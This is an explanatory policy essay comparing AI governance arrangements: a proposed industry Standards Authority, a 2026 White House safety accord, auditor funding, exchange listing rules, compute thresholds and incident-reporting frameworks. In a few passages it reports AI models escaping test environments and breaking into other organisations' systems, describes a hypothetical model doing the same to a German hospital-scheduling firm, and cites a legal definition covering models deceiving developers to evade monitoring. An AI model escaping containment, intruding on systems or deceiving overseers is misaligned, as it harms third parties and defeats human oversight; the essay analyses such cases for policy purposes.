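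An industry body that punishes companies without supervision by a government agency also risks violating antitrust law. The New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a Texas dealer who wasn't a member, without telling him why. In 1963 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law applied, since no agency had the power to review what the exchange had done. In 1975 the Court let the same exchange fix its members' commissions, which would normally be a violation, because the SEC supervised the rates. If the Standards Authority persuaded cloud companies to stop serving a developer that failed its tests, it would be in much the same position as the exchange in 1963.

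### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while the three labs were planning their own body, the White House obtained promises from them and from Meta, Nvidia and xAI. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026) gives the document's title as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These are almost certainly the same document, since both articles describe the same six signatories, date and four commitments in nearly the same words. It has one page of text and one of signatures.

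Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and models that break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls independently.
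4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The concern about models breaking into other systems was topical. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents.

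Banks have long used a comparable arrangement, and for good reason, since one layer may catch a problem that the previous one missed. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended". The weakness is that the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of attacks and it stops 90%, the filter is operating as intended, even if the other 10% are enough to cause a disaster. A stricter auditor could still object to the design, but the four points don't require the company to hire a strict one or to publish the auditor's findings.

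The accord had no dates, but a White House task force agreed some with the companies on 3 December. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in October. The task force’s chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence and has experience of supervising FINRA from his time running the SEC.

| What each company has promised | Deadline |
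|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim for independent directors to meet and check that the company is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

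The auditor arrives a month before the standards are due, which is a little odd. The company might ask the auditor to help write them, but auditors who check their own work are less likely to find fault with it. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the last promise, which is only to "aim" for a meeting. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

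Duball found no enforcement mechanism either. When Trump listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that break their public promises. The government could still punish a signatory in other ways, as it did with Anthropic in June. But companies can't plan for penalties that officials invent after the event, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply them fairly.

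| | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokers who serve the public | Undecided | Voluntary, six companies |
| Rules | FINRA writes them and the SEC approves most of them | Planned, on testing, incidents and auditors | Four general layers, with each company's own minimum standards |
| Inspection | Regular visits and a right to demand documents | Certified auditors, and possibly its own tests | An auditor that the company hires |
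| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None set out | None stated |
| Supervisor | The SEC | None | A task force that tracks progress |

### Who pays the auditor

The accord and the Standards Authority both rely on outside auditors, who have to be paid. Partnership on AI published four reports on AI assurance between February and May 2026, including *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* and *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*. Incentives and trust are connected because whoever pays for an audit may be able to influence the result.

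Several groups have some reason to pay for an audit. A bank that buys a model wants to know that the model won't leak customers' data. An insurer wants to know what it is covering. Investors want warning of a scandal, and governments want warning of more serious harm. But each would rather someone else paid. If an audit costs $5 million and each of 1,000 business customers would pay $20,000 for the information, the audit is worth $20 million to them together, yet no single customer will buy it. In practice the developer usually pays, since it can spread the cost over all its customers.

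The developer then chooses an auditor and decides whether to hire it again. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. An agency that was too strict could lose business to a more lenient one.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, the auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did.

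The researchers randomly chose a group of plants, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, it's unclear from the study how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Measuring smoke is also far easier than measuring whether a model can be trusted. Still, AI developers could adopt all of these changes, including paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

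Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The Standards Authority could instead pay auditors from a common fund, and having it certify them would be a useful start. But if the labs control the authority, a strict auditor might worry about losing its certificate.

Finance also has a partial answer to that problem. Publicly traded American companies have had to buy audits since the 1930s, and they still choose and pay the auditor. In 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron, Congress created a separate board to inspect the auditors. A compulsory levy on publicly traded companies provides most of the board's funding, so a company can't cut its payment to punish the board for being hard on its auditor.

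### Penalties from a stock exchange

Stock exchanges can also make audits compulsory. On 1 December 2026 the Long-Term Stock Exchange, a small American exchange for companies that want patient investors, announced that it had filed proposed AI safety standards with the SEC. The standards would require annual independent examinations and public reporting on companies' AI risk policies and safeguards, according to Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026).

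A stock exchange is a self-regulatory organisation under US law, so it has several things that the Standards Authority lacks. The SEC must approve its rules, and companies agree to follow them when they list their shares. Its strongest sanction is to delist a company, which makes the company's shares harder to sell and alarms investors. Public reporting would also go further than the White House accord, whose auditors report to the board.

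The obvious weakness is that a developer that disliked the annual examination could list on another exchange. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia are all on Nasdaq, and very few companies have ever listed on the Long-Term Stock Exchange. The proposal would matter much more if a large exchange copied it, but exchanges earn fees from listings and have little reason to risk losing their biggest customers.

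A court might also object. In December 2024 a federal appeals court voted nine to eight to strike down Nasdaq's board diversity rules, which the SEC had approved. The majority held that the rules had too little to do with the purposes of securities law, such as preventing fraud. An AI safety rule is easier to justify as investor protection, since an accident could ruin a company, though that argument would be weaker if the rule's main aim were to protect everyone else.

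### Expertise and speed against conflicts of interest

Industry bodies have an advantage in expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts that the people who can test frontier models well increasingly work for private companies. Hassabis argued that substantial industry funding was necessary "to attract world-class technical talent" and pay for the computing for large tests. Government pay scales make it hard for an agency to compete for the same people.

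The other main attraction of self-regulation is speed. Three labs could agree on a testing standard in weeks, while Congress is at an impasse and the president opposes new federal rules. For now, the realistic federal alternative may be no regulation. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step", though it leaves other questions open. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Zuckerberg described it as a start.

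But part of the speed comes from leaving out public comment and the supervisor, the parts of FINRA that protect everyone else. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. No voter or legislature has given the Standards Authority a mandate to decide how much danger the public should accept, and foreign governments would have even less reason to defer to it.

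Rivals also object to the labs writing rules for them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Cohere has an interest in saying so and came last in the SaferAI study of safety frameworks, but the worry is reasonable. A testing programme that costs $20 million a year is a minor expense for Google but might be a serious one for a company of Cohere's size. The founders could write standards that smaller developers have no say in but later have to meet. The founders might also make the standards too weak, for the same reasons that companies can weaken coalition guidance.

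A supervisor doesn't guarantee good results either. FINRA's five powers make it possible to catch a cheat, but only if FINRA uses them. It received credible warnings about the financier Allen Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but he kept running a $7 billion fraud until the SEC acted in 2009. The SEC's staff had suspected him since 1997.

The Council on Foreign Relations article, whose authors include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and NIST, doesn't reject the FINRA model but recommends separating three functions, in both organisation and funding: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools, and evaluating the models. Under its proposal, companies could pay for the shared tools, perhaps through MLCommons, but no money from AI companies should fund the writing of the definitions. The article also calls for guaranteed access to models,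 which developers now grant one release at a time under non-disclosure agreements, and warns that a body with early access to every leading model would be a prime target for spies.

FINRA doesn't meet the funding test, because brokers pay for the body that writes their rules. Its main protections are SEC oversight and a board with more public members than industry members. The Standards Authority would depart further from the advice, because three developers plan to create a single body that writes the standards, certifies the auditors and perhaps runs the tests. Having a separate body write the standards would be the most valuable change and probably the hardest to fund. Congress or philanthropies would have to provide the money, and a philanthropy whose wealth is in AI shares would hardly be neutral.

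## What interoperability means and where frameworks differ

If the three labs launch their Standards Authority, a developer that sells its models everywhere will have to work out how the Authority's rules and those of the EU, California and New York fit together. Policymakers call this fit interoperability. *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, a 2024 Partnership on AI study by Howell and Ifayemi, distinguishes three kinds.

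- **Policy interoperability** is how far two frameworks' requirements are compatible, so that meeting one helps to meet the other. If California and the EU accepted the same incident report, a developer would have to write it only once.
- **Institutional interoperability** is how far oversight bodies can cooperate or accept one another's work. If British government testers have already examined a model for dangerous biological knowledge, their Japanese counterparts might use the results instead of repeating the tests.
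- **Technical interoperability** is how well systems or products work with one another. One company's AI agent can book a meeting in another company's calendar only if both programs use a message format that the other can read.

Countries with very different laws can share test results, and products can work together even when their makers follow incompatible rules. The study concerns policy interoperability and, to a lesser extent, institutional interoperability.

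There are also two ways to judge policy interoperability. One is how easily a company can comply with both frameworks. The other, which the Partnership considers more important, is whether the frameworks produce consistent practices that auditors and researchers can compare across borders. Two frameworks that required almost nothing would be easy to comply with but would do little to make companies' practices consistent or comparable.

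### From identical rules to direct conflict

Policy interoperability is a matter of degree. Two frameworks are most interoperable when they have the same content. For example, if two governments both require their suppliers to have an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, one audit satisfies both.

Some rules fall in the middle because a company can follow them together, but only with extra work. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, while starting in January 2027, New York's act will give them 72 hours. A developer that reports everything within 72 hours will meet both deadlines, but it must still send a separate report to each state and check two definitions of an incident.

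At the other end, following one rule means breaking the other. Some of the experts whom Howell and Ifayemi consulted worried that making developers keep detailed records of the personal data in their training sets might conflict with privacy law, which requires companies to keep as little personal data as possible. Other experts disagreed, and a developer could perhaps describe the categories of data without keeping the data itself.

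According to the study, most problems are likely to come from the middle of the spectrum. This seems right, because direct conflicts are embarrassing enough for someone to fix, and filling out a second form is only an annoyance.

### The eight frameworks

The study examines documentation, the information that developers record for regulators, customers or the public. One reason for this focus is that foundation models have too many uses for regulators to treat them like ordinary products. Companies that build on a model and auditors who check it rely on the developer's documentation, which is much more useful if it is comparable.

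Howell and Ifayemi reviewed eight frameworks, consulted experts from companies, civil society and universities, and tested their early conclusions in an online workshop in August 2024. The frameworks were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries
- the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a treaty that binds the states that ratify it and not companies directly
- the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 countries issued in 2023 for developers of the most advanced systems
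- the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments
- the EU AI Act
- Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023
- NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, with its generative AI profile
- the British government's 2023 white paper on AI and its follow-up, which leave most matters to existing regulators

Only the EU act and the US order placed binding duties on model developers. The selection also leaves out China, which already had binding rules on generative AI and is home to many leading developers. The study describes its list as far from complete and drawn mostly from the Global North.

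Four of the frameworks link documents to particular stages in a model's life.

| Stage | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 | NIST framework and profile | Hiroshima code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk | Report powerful models and their cybersecurity to the Commerce Department | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |
| Before or at release | Technical documentation, information for downstream developers, public summary of training data | Report red-teaming results to the Commerce Department | Record risks, tests, limits, data policies and environmental effects | Technical documentation, transparency reports, instructions for use |
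| After release | Report serious incidents | Nothing specific | Report incidents and performance | Keep "appropriate documentation" of reported incidents |
| Throughout | Nothing specific | Nothing specific | Record processes and management systems | Update technical documentation, record datasets and decisions |

The other four frameworks call for transparency without tying it to a stage. The Seoul commitments, for example, ask companies to publish what their models can do and how they assess risks.

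The study found no significant conflicts, mainly because the texts contained so little detail. Under the Hiroshima code, for example, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information", a phrase the code never defines. A developer that provides information one country considers meaningful is unlikely to break another country's rule by doing so. The lack of conflict in 2024 was therefore weak evidence that governments agreed.

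The EU AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, while the Hiroshima code recommends only that they document their datasets. The act also requires developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, while the code recommends only that they keep records of them.

An earlier paper, *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), compared six government policies with a list of 100 things a developer could disclose, from the size of its datasets to how often users break its rules. The EU act, then still in draft, covered 30 of them, the Hiroshima code 12 and the US order five. Together, the six policies covered 43. None covered the workers who label data, and the US order required disclosure only to the government. These counts depend on what the researchers chose to list, but they support the conclusion that most of the policies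 were vague.

Howell and Ifayemi predicted that conflicts could appear once governments filled in the details, and the rules on disclosing training data have since become an example. In July 2025 the European Commission issued a template for public summaries of training data, in which large developers list the top 10% of internet domains they scraped, by amount of content. A California law, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish whether their datasets include copyrighted or personal information and when they collected the data. A developer can comply with both but has to write two summaries of the same data.

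### One model and two thresholds

A developer needs to know whether two frameworks apply to its model before comparing what they require. Several frameworks use compute thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a common approximation for large language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

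Parameters are the numbers a model learns, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the parameter should change.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is close to the compute used to train a real model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations.

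The developer can check the result against its hardware records by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Training this model would take about 53 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second.

| Rule | Threshold | What it means for this model |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Above the line, so the law presumes systemic risk |
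| US order of 2023, until its revocation | 10^26 | Below the line, so no report to the Commerce Department on this ground |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Below the line, so not a frontier model |

In Europe, the developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, which may be before training ends. The act's duties for models with systemic risk then apply, though the developer can argue to the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computation used to train it. In California, SB 53 doesn't require the developer to have a safety framework if this is its largest model.

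The model could still become a frontier model in California. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, explains that the state's threshold also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The developer would cross 10^26 operations if it used more than 6.4 × 10^25 additional operations on such training, nearly twice the amount used in the original run.

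A compute threshold is objective only if everyone agrees on what to count. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data that isn't publicly available, even if the developer discards most of that data. SB 53's definition doesn't mention synthetic data.

That can determine whether a smaller model is covered. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. Suppose the developer had another model of the same size write 10 trillion tokens of text and kept only the best trillion for training. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, so the EU's stricter rules apply.

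The Commission also allows an error of 30% either way. An honest estimate of 9 × 10^24 could therefore represent anything from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, a range that spans the threshold. A developer that trains a smaller model to imitate a "parent" model does not have to count the computation that went into the parent, so a fairly capable model can stay below the threshold.

Two frameworks can use the same number for different rules. Under the US order, 10^23 training operations was the threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In the EU, the same number helps decide whether something counts as a general-purpose AI model. The order was mainly about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, while the EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole. If both governments revised their thresholds to fit the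 risks they cared about, the thresholds could easily move further apart.

The thresholds also become outdated quickly. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably exceeded 10^25. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with plausible scenarios ranging from 10 to 80. It estimates that the largest training runs grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. At that rate, they take about 18 months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the European and Californian thresholds. A threshold that governments spent two years negotiating could therefore be out of date when they signed it.

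### What the study recommended and what happened next

Howell and Ifayemi asked governments to agree, through the OECD and the international AI summits, on which models need extra rules. They expected that agreement on documents would then be easier, because the tests and safeguards worth recording depend on which models and risks a framework covers.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025), which left the EU act as the only one of the eight frameworks with binding duties for developers. SB 53 brought back the 10^26 threshold in September 2025, so European officials who want to match the American threshold now have to align with a state law that the federal government may try to override.

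The EU has not settled its own threshold either. In 2025 the regulatory news service MLex reported that the Commission planned to update it and that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local firms. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to a change, although experts and EU governments had urged one and tens of additional models would probably exceed the threshold within months.

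The study proposed that the G7 turn the Hiroshima code into a more detailed text during Canada's presidency in 2025, in step with the EU's code of practice. It suggested that the Hiroshima code might even become detailed enough to serve as a code of practice under the EU act, which would have let a developer follow one text in Europe, Japan and North America. Canada's presidency instead concentrated on helping businesses and governments adopt AI. The G7 got a common reporting form that year, but not a more detailed code.

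The study also asked the drafters of the EU code to make it compatible with other leading frameworks where practicable, and this request was more successful. The code's safety chapter builds on the kind of framework that companies had promised in Seoul, so signatories could adapt documents they already had. The study probably had little to do with this, because the AI Act already required the AI Office to take international approaches into account, and the companies' frameworks were the obvious place to start.

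Standards bodies were supposed to prioritize standard documents for models and datasets, and to help civil society and poorer countries take part. According to the study, these groups rarely take part because of membership fees, paywalled drafts, and years of technical meetings. It also warns that standards take a long time to develop and need a scientific consensus that doesn't yet exist for many of the risks.

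The warning about time was justified. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the European bodies writing standards for high-risk AI systems missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first standard only in October 2026. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. In the US, NIST began work in 2025 on a preliminary text for a standard on documenting models and datasets, but this is only an early step toward an international standard.

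Howell and Ifayemi also called for stronger government safety institutes and more shared research, especially to support documentation standards. An international panel of experts published its full report on AI safety in January 2025, and the UN General Assembly set up a separate scientific panel that August. Both panels can help governments agree on the evidence, but neither was set up to design documentation such as model cards.

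The institutes survived, but their priorities changed. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The study described a hoped-for future in which institutes with similar functions recognise one another's evaluations. This gets harder as governments increasingly treat those evaluations as a matter of national security.

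Progress was easiest where experts could act without a new agreement between governments. The study listed the threshold recommendation first because so much else depended on it, but that recommendation has made almost no progress.

### Would alignment deliver what its supporters promise?

The usual argument for aligning frameworks is that it would cut costs, make evidence comparable and stop companies from seeking out lenient rules. The argument is stronger for some of these benefits than for others.

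Interoperability saves money, but mostly for companies that hardly need it. Suppose a developer sells a model in five jurisdictions, and each requires a document that takes 300 hours to write. If the rules are entirely separate, the developer spends 1,500 hours. If 200 of the 300 hours go into material that all five accept, it spends 200 + (5 × 100) = 700 hours. At $150 an hour, it saves $120,000, which is trivial for a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run.

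The same sum would matter to a start-up with ten employees, but such a company rarely trains models large enough to face the strictest rules. It benefits indirectly, because it can compare models from three countries by reading three documents in the same format before building on one. Those documents may also help it meet its own legal duties.

Developers can reuse only some of their work across frameworks. Bommasani and colleagues argue that a standard transparency report could reduce compliance costs because requirements overlap. But by their count, 12 of the EU act's 30 items appeared in none of the other five policies, so a developer would have to prepare at least those 12 separately.

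**Comparable evidence** is a better argument. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to report how they moderate content. Bommasani and colleagues note that, in the first round of reports, X disclosed having more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English but at most two each for Bulgarian, Croatian, Dutch, Hebrew, Italian, Latvian and Polish. X would have had little reason to include that statistic in a voluntary report.

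But a shared form isn't enough if companies fill it in differently. Google compared its Gemini model with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. It had given Gemini 32 sample answers and prompted it to reason step by step, while the GPT-4 score came from a version of the test with five samples and no such prompting. Both results could be reported as an "MMLU score" and still mislead anyone who compared them. To make evidence comparable, frameworks need the same rules for how to run a test as well as whether to report it. Most of the frameworks in the 2024 study didn't come close to this.

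The argument about **lenient rules** is the weakest of the three, at least in its simple form. A factory can escape a pollution law by moving abroad, but the EU act applies to any model on the European market, wherever its developer is based. A developer can still withhold a product from that market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming multimodal Llama model in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. European users then go without the product, and their governments come under pressure to relax the rules.

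Alignment could reduce this pressure, because a company can't credibly threaten to favour other markets if they all have the same rules. But this works only if nearly all the large markets join and stay in. Within months of the study's publication, a new US president revoked the executive order included in the comparison, and no agreement on thresholds would have prevented that.

### The lowest common denominator and the value of variety

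Critics of policy alignment fear that governments will agree only on what the least demanding of them already accepts. In Bommasani and colleagues' figures, no item appeared in all six policies, and the most widely shared items, such as a description of a model's limitations, appeared in five. Governments that kept only what every policy had in common would therefore have nothing left, whereas keeping everything that at least one policy required would give them 43 items.

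The dispute over thresholds shows the same risk, because governments can easily present a cut in their own rules as a step towards international harmony. Raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 would be a simple way to match California, but it would also exempt some European companies. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large 2, a French model, took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the current threshold and far below the higher one. Still, there are reasonable arguments for revising a number from 2023, and MLex reports that Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the safety chapter of the EU code, supports doing so.

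A different objection is that nobody knows yet which rules work, so countries and states should try several. Brookings, an American think tank, calls California a "test bed" for governing frontier models. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, Governor Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) notes that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation. A state can pass that legislation alone, but a government bound by an international threshold would first need the other governments to agree.

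This is a good argument against making all rules the same, but a poor one against common records. If California requires reports within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, both states need to count the same events as incidents for researchers to find out whether faster reporting helps.

Howell and Ifayemi largely accept both objections. They write that identical regulation is not a reasonable aim, that countries have legitimate differences, and that alignment matters more for documentation than for some other parts of AI policy. They answer the objection about the lowest common denominator by saying that interoperability is not an end in itself. They argue that governments should pursue it "when a good baseline of practice has first been achieved" and should include civil society and countries outside the Global North in deciding what is good.

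The reply's goal is right but hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. Howell and Ifayemi also advise governments to start early, before incompatible rules become entrenched, yet they report that experts don't yet agree on what good documentation is. Starting now could therefore help entrench a bad baseline, but a government that waits for a good one may be too late to align.

A common minimum would ease this problem. Governments could agree on a list of items with exact definitions, such as what counts as an incident and how to report a test score, and each could still require more. The EU would keep its 30 items, California could experiment, and developers would have less work. The list would probably start out short because any government can refuse a minimum above its own rules, just as companies can refuse a voluntary text they find too demanding. The US order of 2023 would have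 supplied only five items.

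## Ways to make frameworks work together

Governments that want a common minimum can publish a table that matches one framework to another, give every company the same form, run the same test everywhere, or accept each other's results. An incident that a developer must report in several places is a good example for comparing what each method achieves.

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, according to the legal publication Lawfare, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models. OpenAI's researchers had been testing the models' hacking abilities with the usual safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

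Suppose another developer has a similar accident with a frontier model that it already sells through an API in Europe and California. During a hacking test, the model escapes the test environment and breaks into a German company that stores hospital appointments. The company restores its service within a day, and no one is injured. On 1 March 2027, the developer learns that its model was responsible. The developer has signed the EU code, follows the Partnership on AI's guidance and fills in the G7's reporting form.

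### One incident under four texts

| | Partnership on AI's guidance | EU code | California's SB 53 | G7 form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | "Critical incidents", under criteria it doesn't supply | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of model weights, or from loss of control; catastrophic harm; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | No definition |
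| Recipient | "Appropriate regulators and partners" | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police if there is imminent danger | The OECD, which collects descriptions of company practice |
| Deadline | None | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | None, though the OECD encourages yearly updates |
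| Publicity | Recommends sharing anonymised data | Confidential | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | Published in full |
| The German break-in | Report it, if the developer considers it critical | Report by 6 March | Probably no duty to report | No place to report it |

The EU deadlines come from the code's safety chapter, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute. A cyberattack has a five-day deadline. If the break-in had seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the developer would have had two days. If a patient had died, the deadline for the death would have been ten days, but the five-day deadline for the breach would still have applied.

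California's law requires developers to report any "critical safety incident", according to its text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. A break-in that injures nobody and does far less than $1 billion in damage isn't covered by most of that term's definition. It might still count if the model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, provided that the test wasn't designed to provoke such deception and that the behaviour showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deciding whether it meets those conditions could take the developer's lawyers longer than the 15 days allowed for reporting.

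SB 53 has two definitions of "critical safety incident." The one in the law's whistleblower protections (California Labor Code section 1107) covers theft of model weights that causes death, injury or property damage, while the one for company reports covers such theft only if it causes death or injury.

Partnership on AI's guidance is broad enough to cover the break-in but sets no deadline for reporting, and the Partnership notes that baseline practices for reporting are "still emerging". Its checklist for closed frontier models also omits incident reporting, which matters here because one of the two models in the OpenAI case was unreleased.

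### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that lists, for each requirement in one framework, the passages in another that cover the same thing. NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* lists about a dozen for its AI Risk Management Framework, many of them by outside contributors. Microsoft supplied the one for ISO/IEC 42001. Japan's AI safety institute and NIST matched their terminology in April 2024 and their concepts five months later.

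Some rows in the table that matches NIST's recommendations to ISO clauses work well. For example, NIST recommends training staff in AI risk, and the table matches this to the ISO clause on competence. A company that already keeps training records for its ISO auditor can reuse them.

The row on incidents works much less well. NIST's item Manage 4.3 is about telling the people concerned, "including affected communities", when something goes wrong. The NIST table matches it to ISO passages on management reviews, information for interested parties, and monitoring. The ISO control called "Communication of incidents" appears instead beside an item on documenting test sets and metrics, probably by mistake. The table also gives ISO control B.3.2 two different titles.

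Even if the row were corrected, the ISO control and the NIST item would differ in scope. The ISO control calls for a plan to tell the AI system's *users* about incidents. The German company never used the model, so the developer could satisfy ISO without telling the company or its patients anything, whereas NIST's item would cover both. The ISO requirement is also stricter, because an auditor can refuse to certify a company that fails it, and NIST's framework offers no certification.

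A table comparing NIST's generative AI profile with AI Verify, a testing framework backed by Singapore's government, has the same problem on a larger scale. The table, published in May 2025, matches more than 200 actions in the profile to at least one item each in AI Verify (NIST, 2025). Fifteen of the actions match the same item, Accountability 9.5.4. One of the 15 is to decide what an incident report must contain, and another is to report incidents as the law requires. The table contains only code numbers, so a company that has met item 9.5.4 can't tell from it which of the 15 actions it has also done.

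The matches are looser still in an earlier table, NIST (2023), which pairs a single broad NIST row on policies and procedures with items in nine areas of AI Verify, from fairness to security. IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind AI Verify, called the two frameworks "aligned" in the headline of its announcement. NIST is more careful and warns that a listing doesn't imply that either text fully covers the other.

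Crosswalks also go out of date. NIST still lists a January 2023 table that covers the proposed EU AI Act as it stood before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models.

Current crosswalks help readers who know both texts find related passages, but they are poor evidence that a company complies with either text. A third column that marked each match as full, partial or merely related would fix many of their problems, though it would require some awkward conversations between the agencies.

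### The G7's shared form

With a shared form, companies answer the same questions wherever they are based. The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct asks developers of advanced AI to take 11 actions, and in February 2025 the OECD launched a form on which they can describe what they do about each. OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has 39 questions in seven sections:

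- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency about advanced systems
- governance and incident management
- labelling AI-generated content
- research on safety and risks to society
- benefits for people and the world

Several questions mention incidents, including one about whether the company documents the steps it takes to address them and another about whether it shares information about them with others and the public. The developer in the example could truthfully answer yes to both without mentioning Germany.

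The first round produced 25 reports. By 19 November 2026, the OECD's list had another 35, all published since the start of October. At least 44 organisations have filed a report, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, a French public transport operator and a preparatory school in South Korea. Neither Meta nor xAI appears by name.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 of the first-round reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews with some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described the whole company, ten mixed company policy with particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight companies wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers. As a result, answers to the same question often covered different things.

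Most answers were also too general to check. Companies described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and often didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questions, many of which ask whether a company does something rather than how. The large developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy pages instead. Because companies can edit those pages, the links make it hard to track changes from year to year.

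The OECD's own analysis of 20 reports was more positive. Its press release, which EACCNY reposted as *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, emphasises that many organisations are developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate risks. Both accounts can be right, because a company can have good methods and describe them badly. But the OECD doesn't verify submissions, so its analysis shows only what companies say they do.

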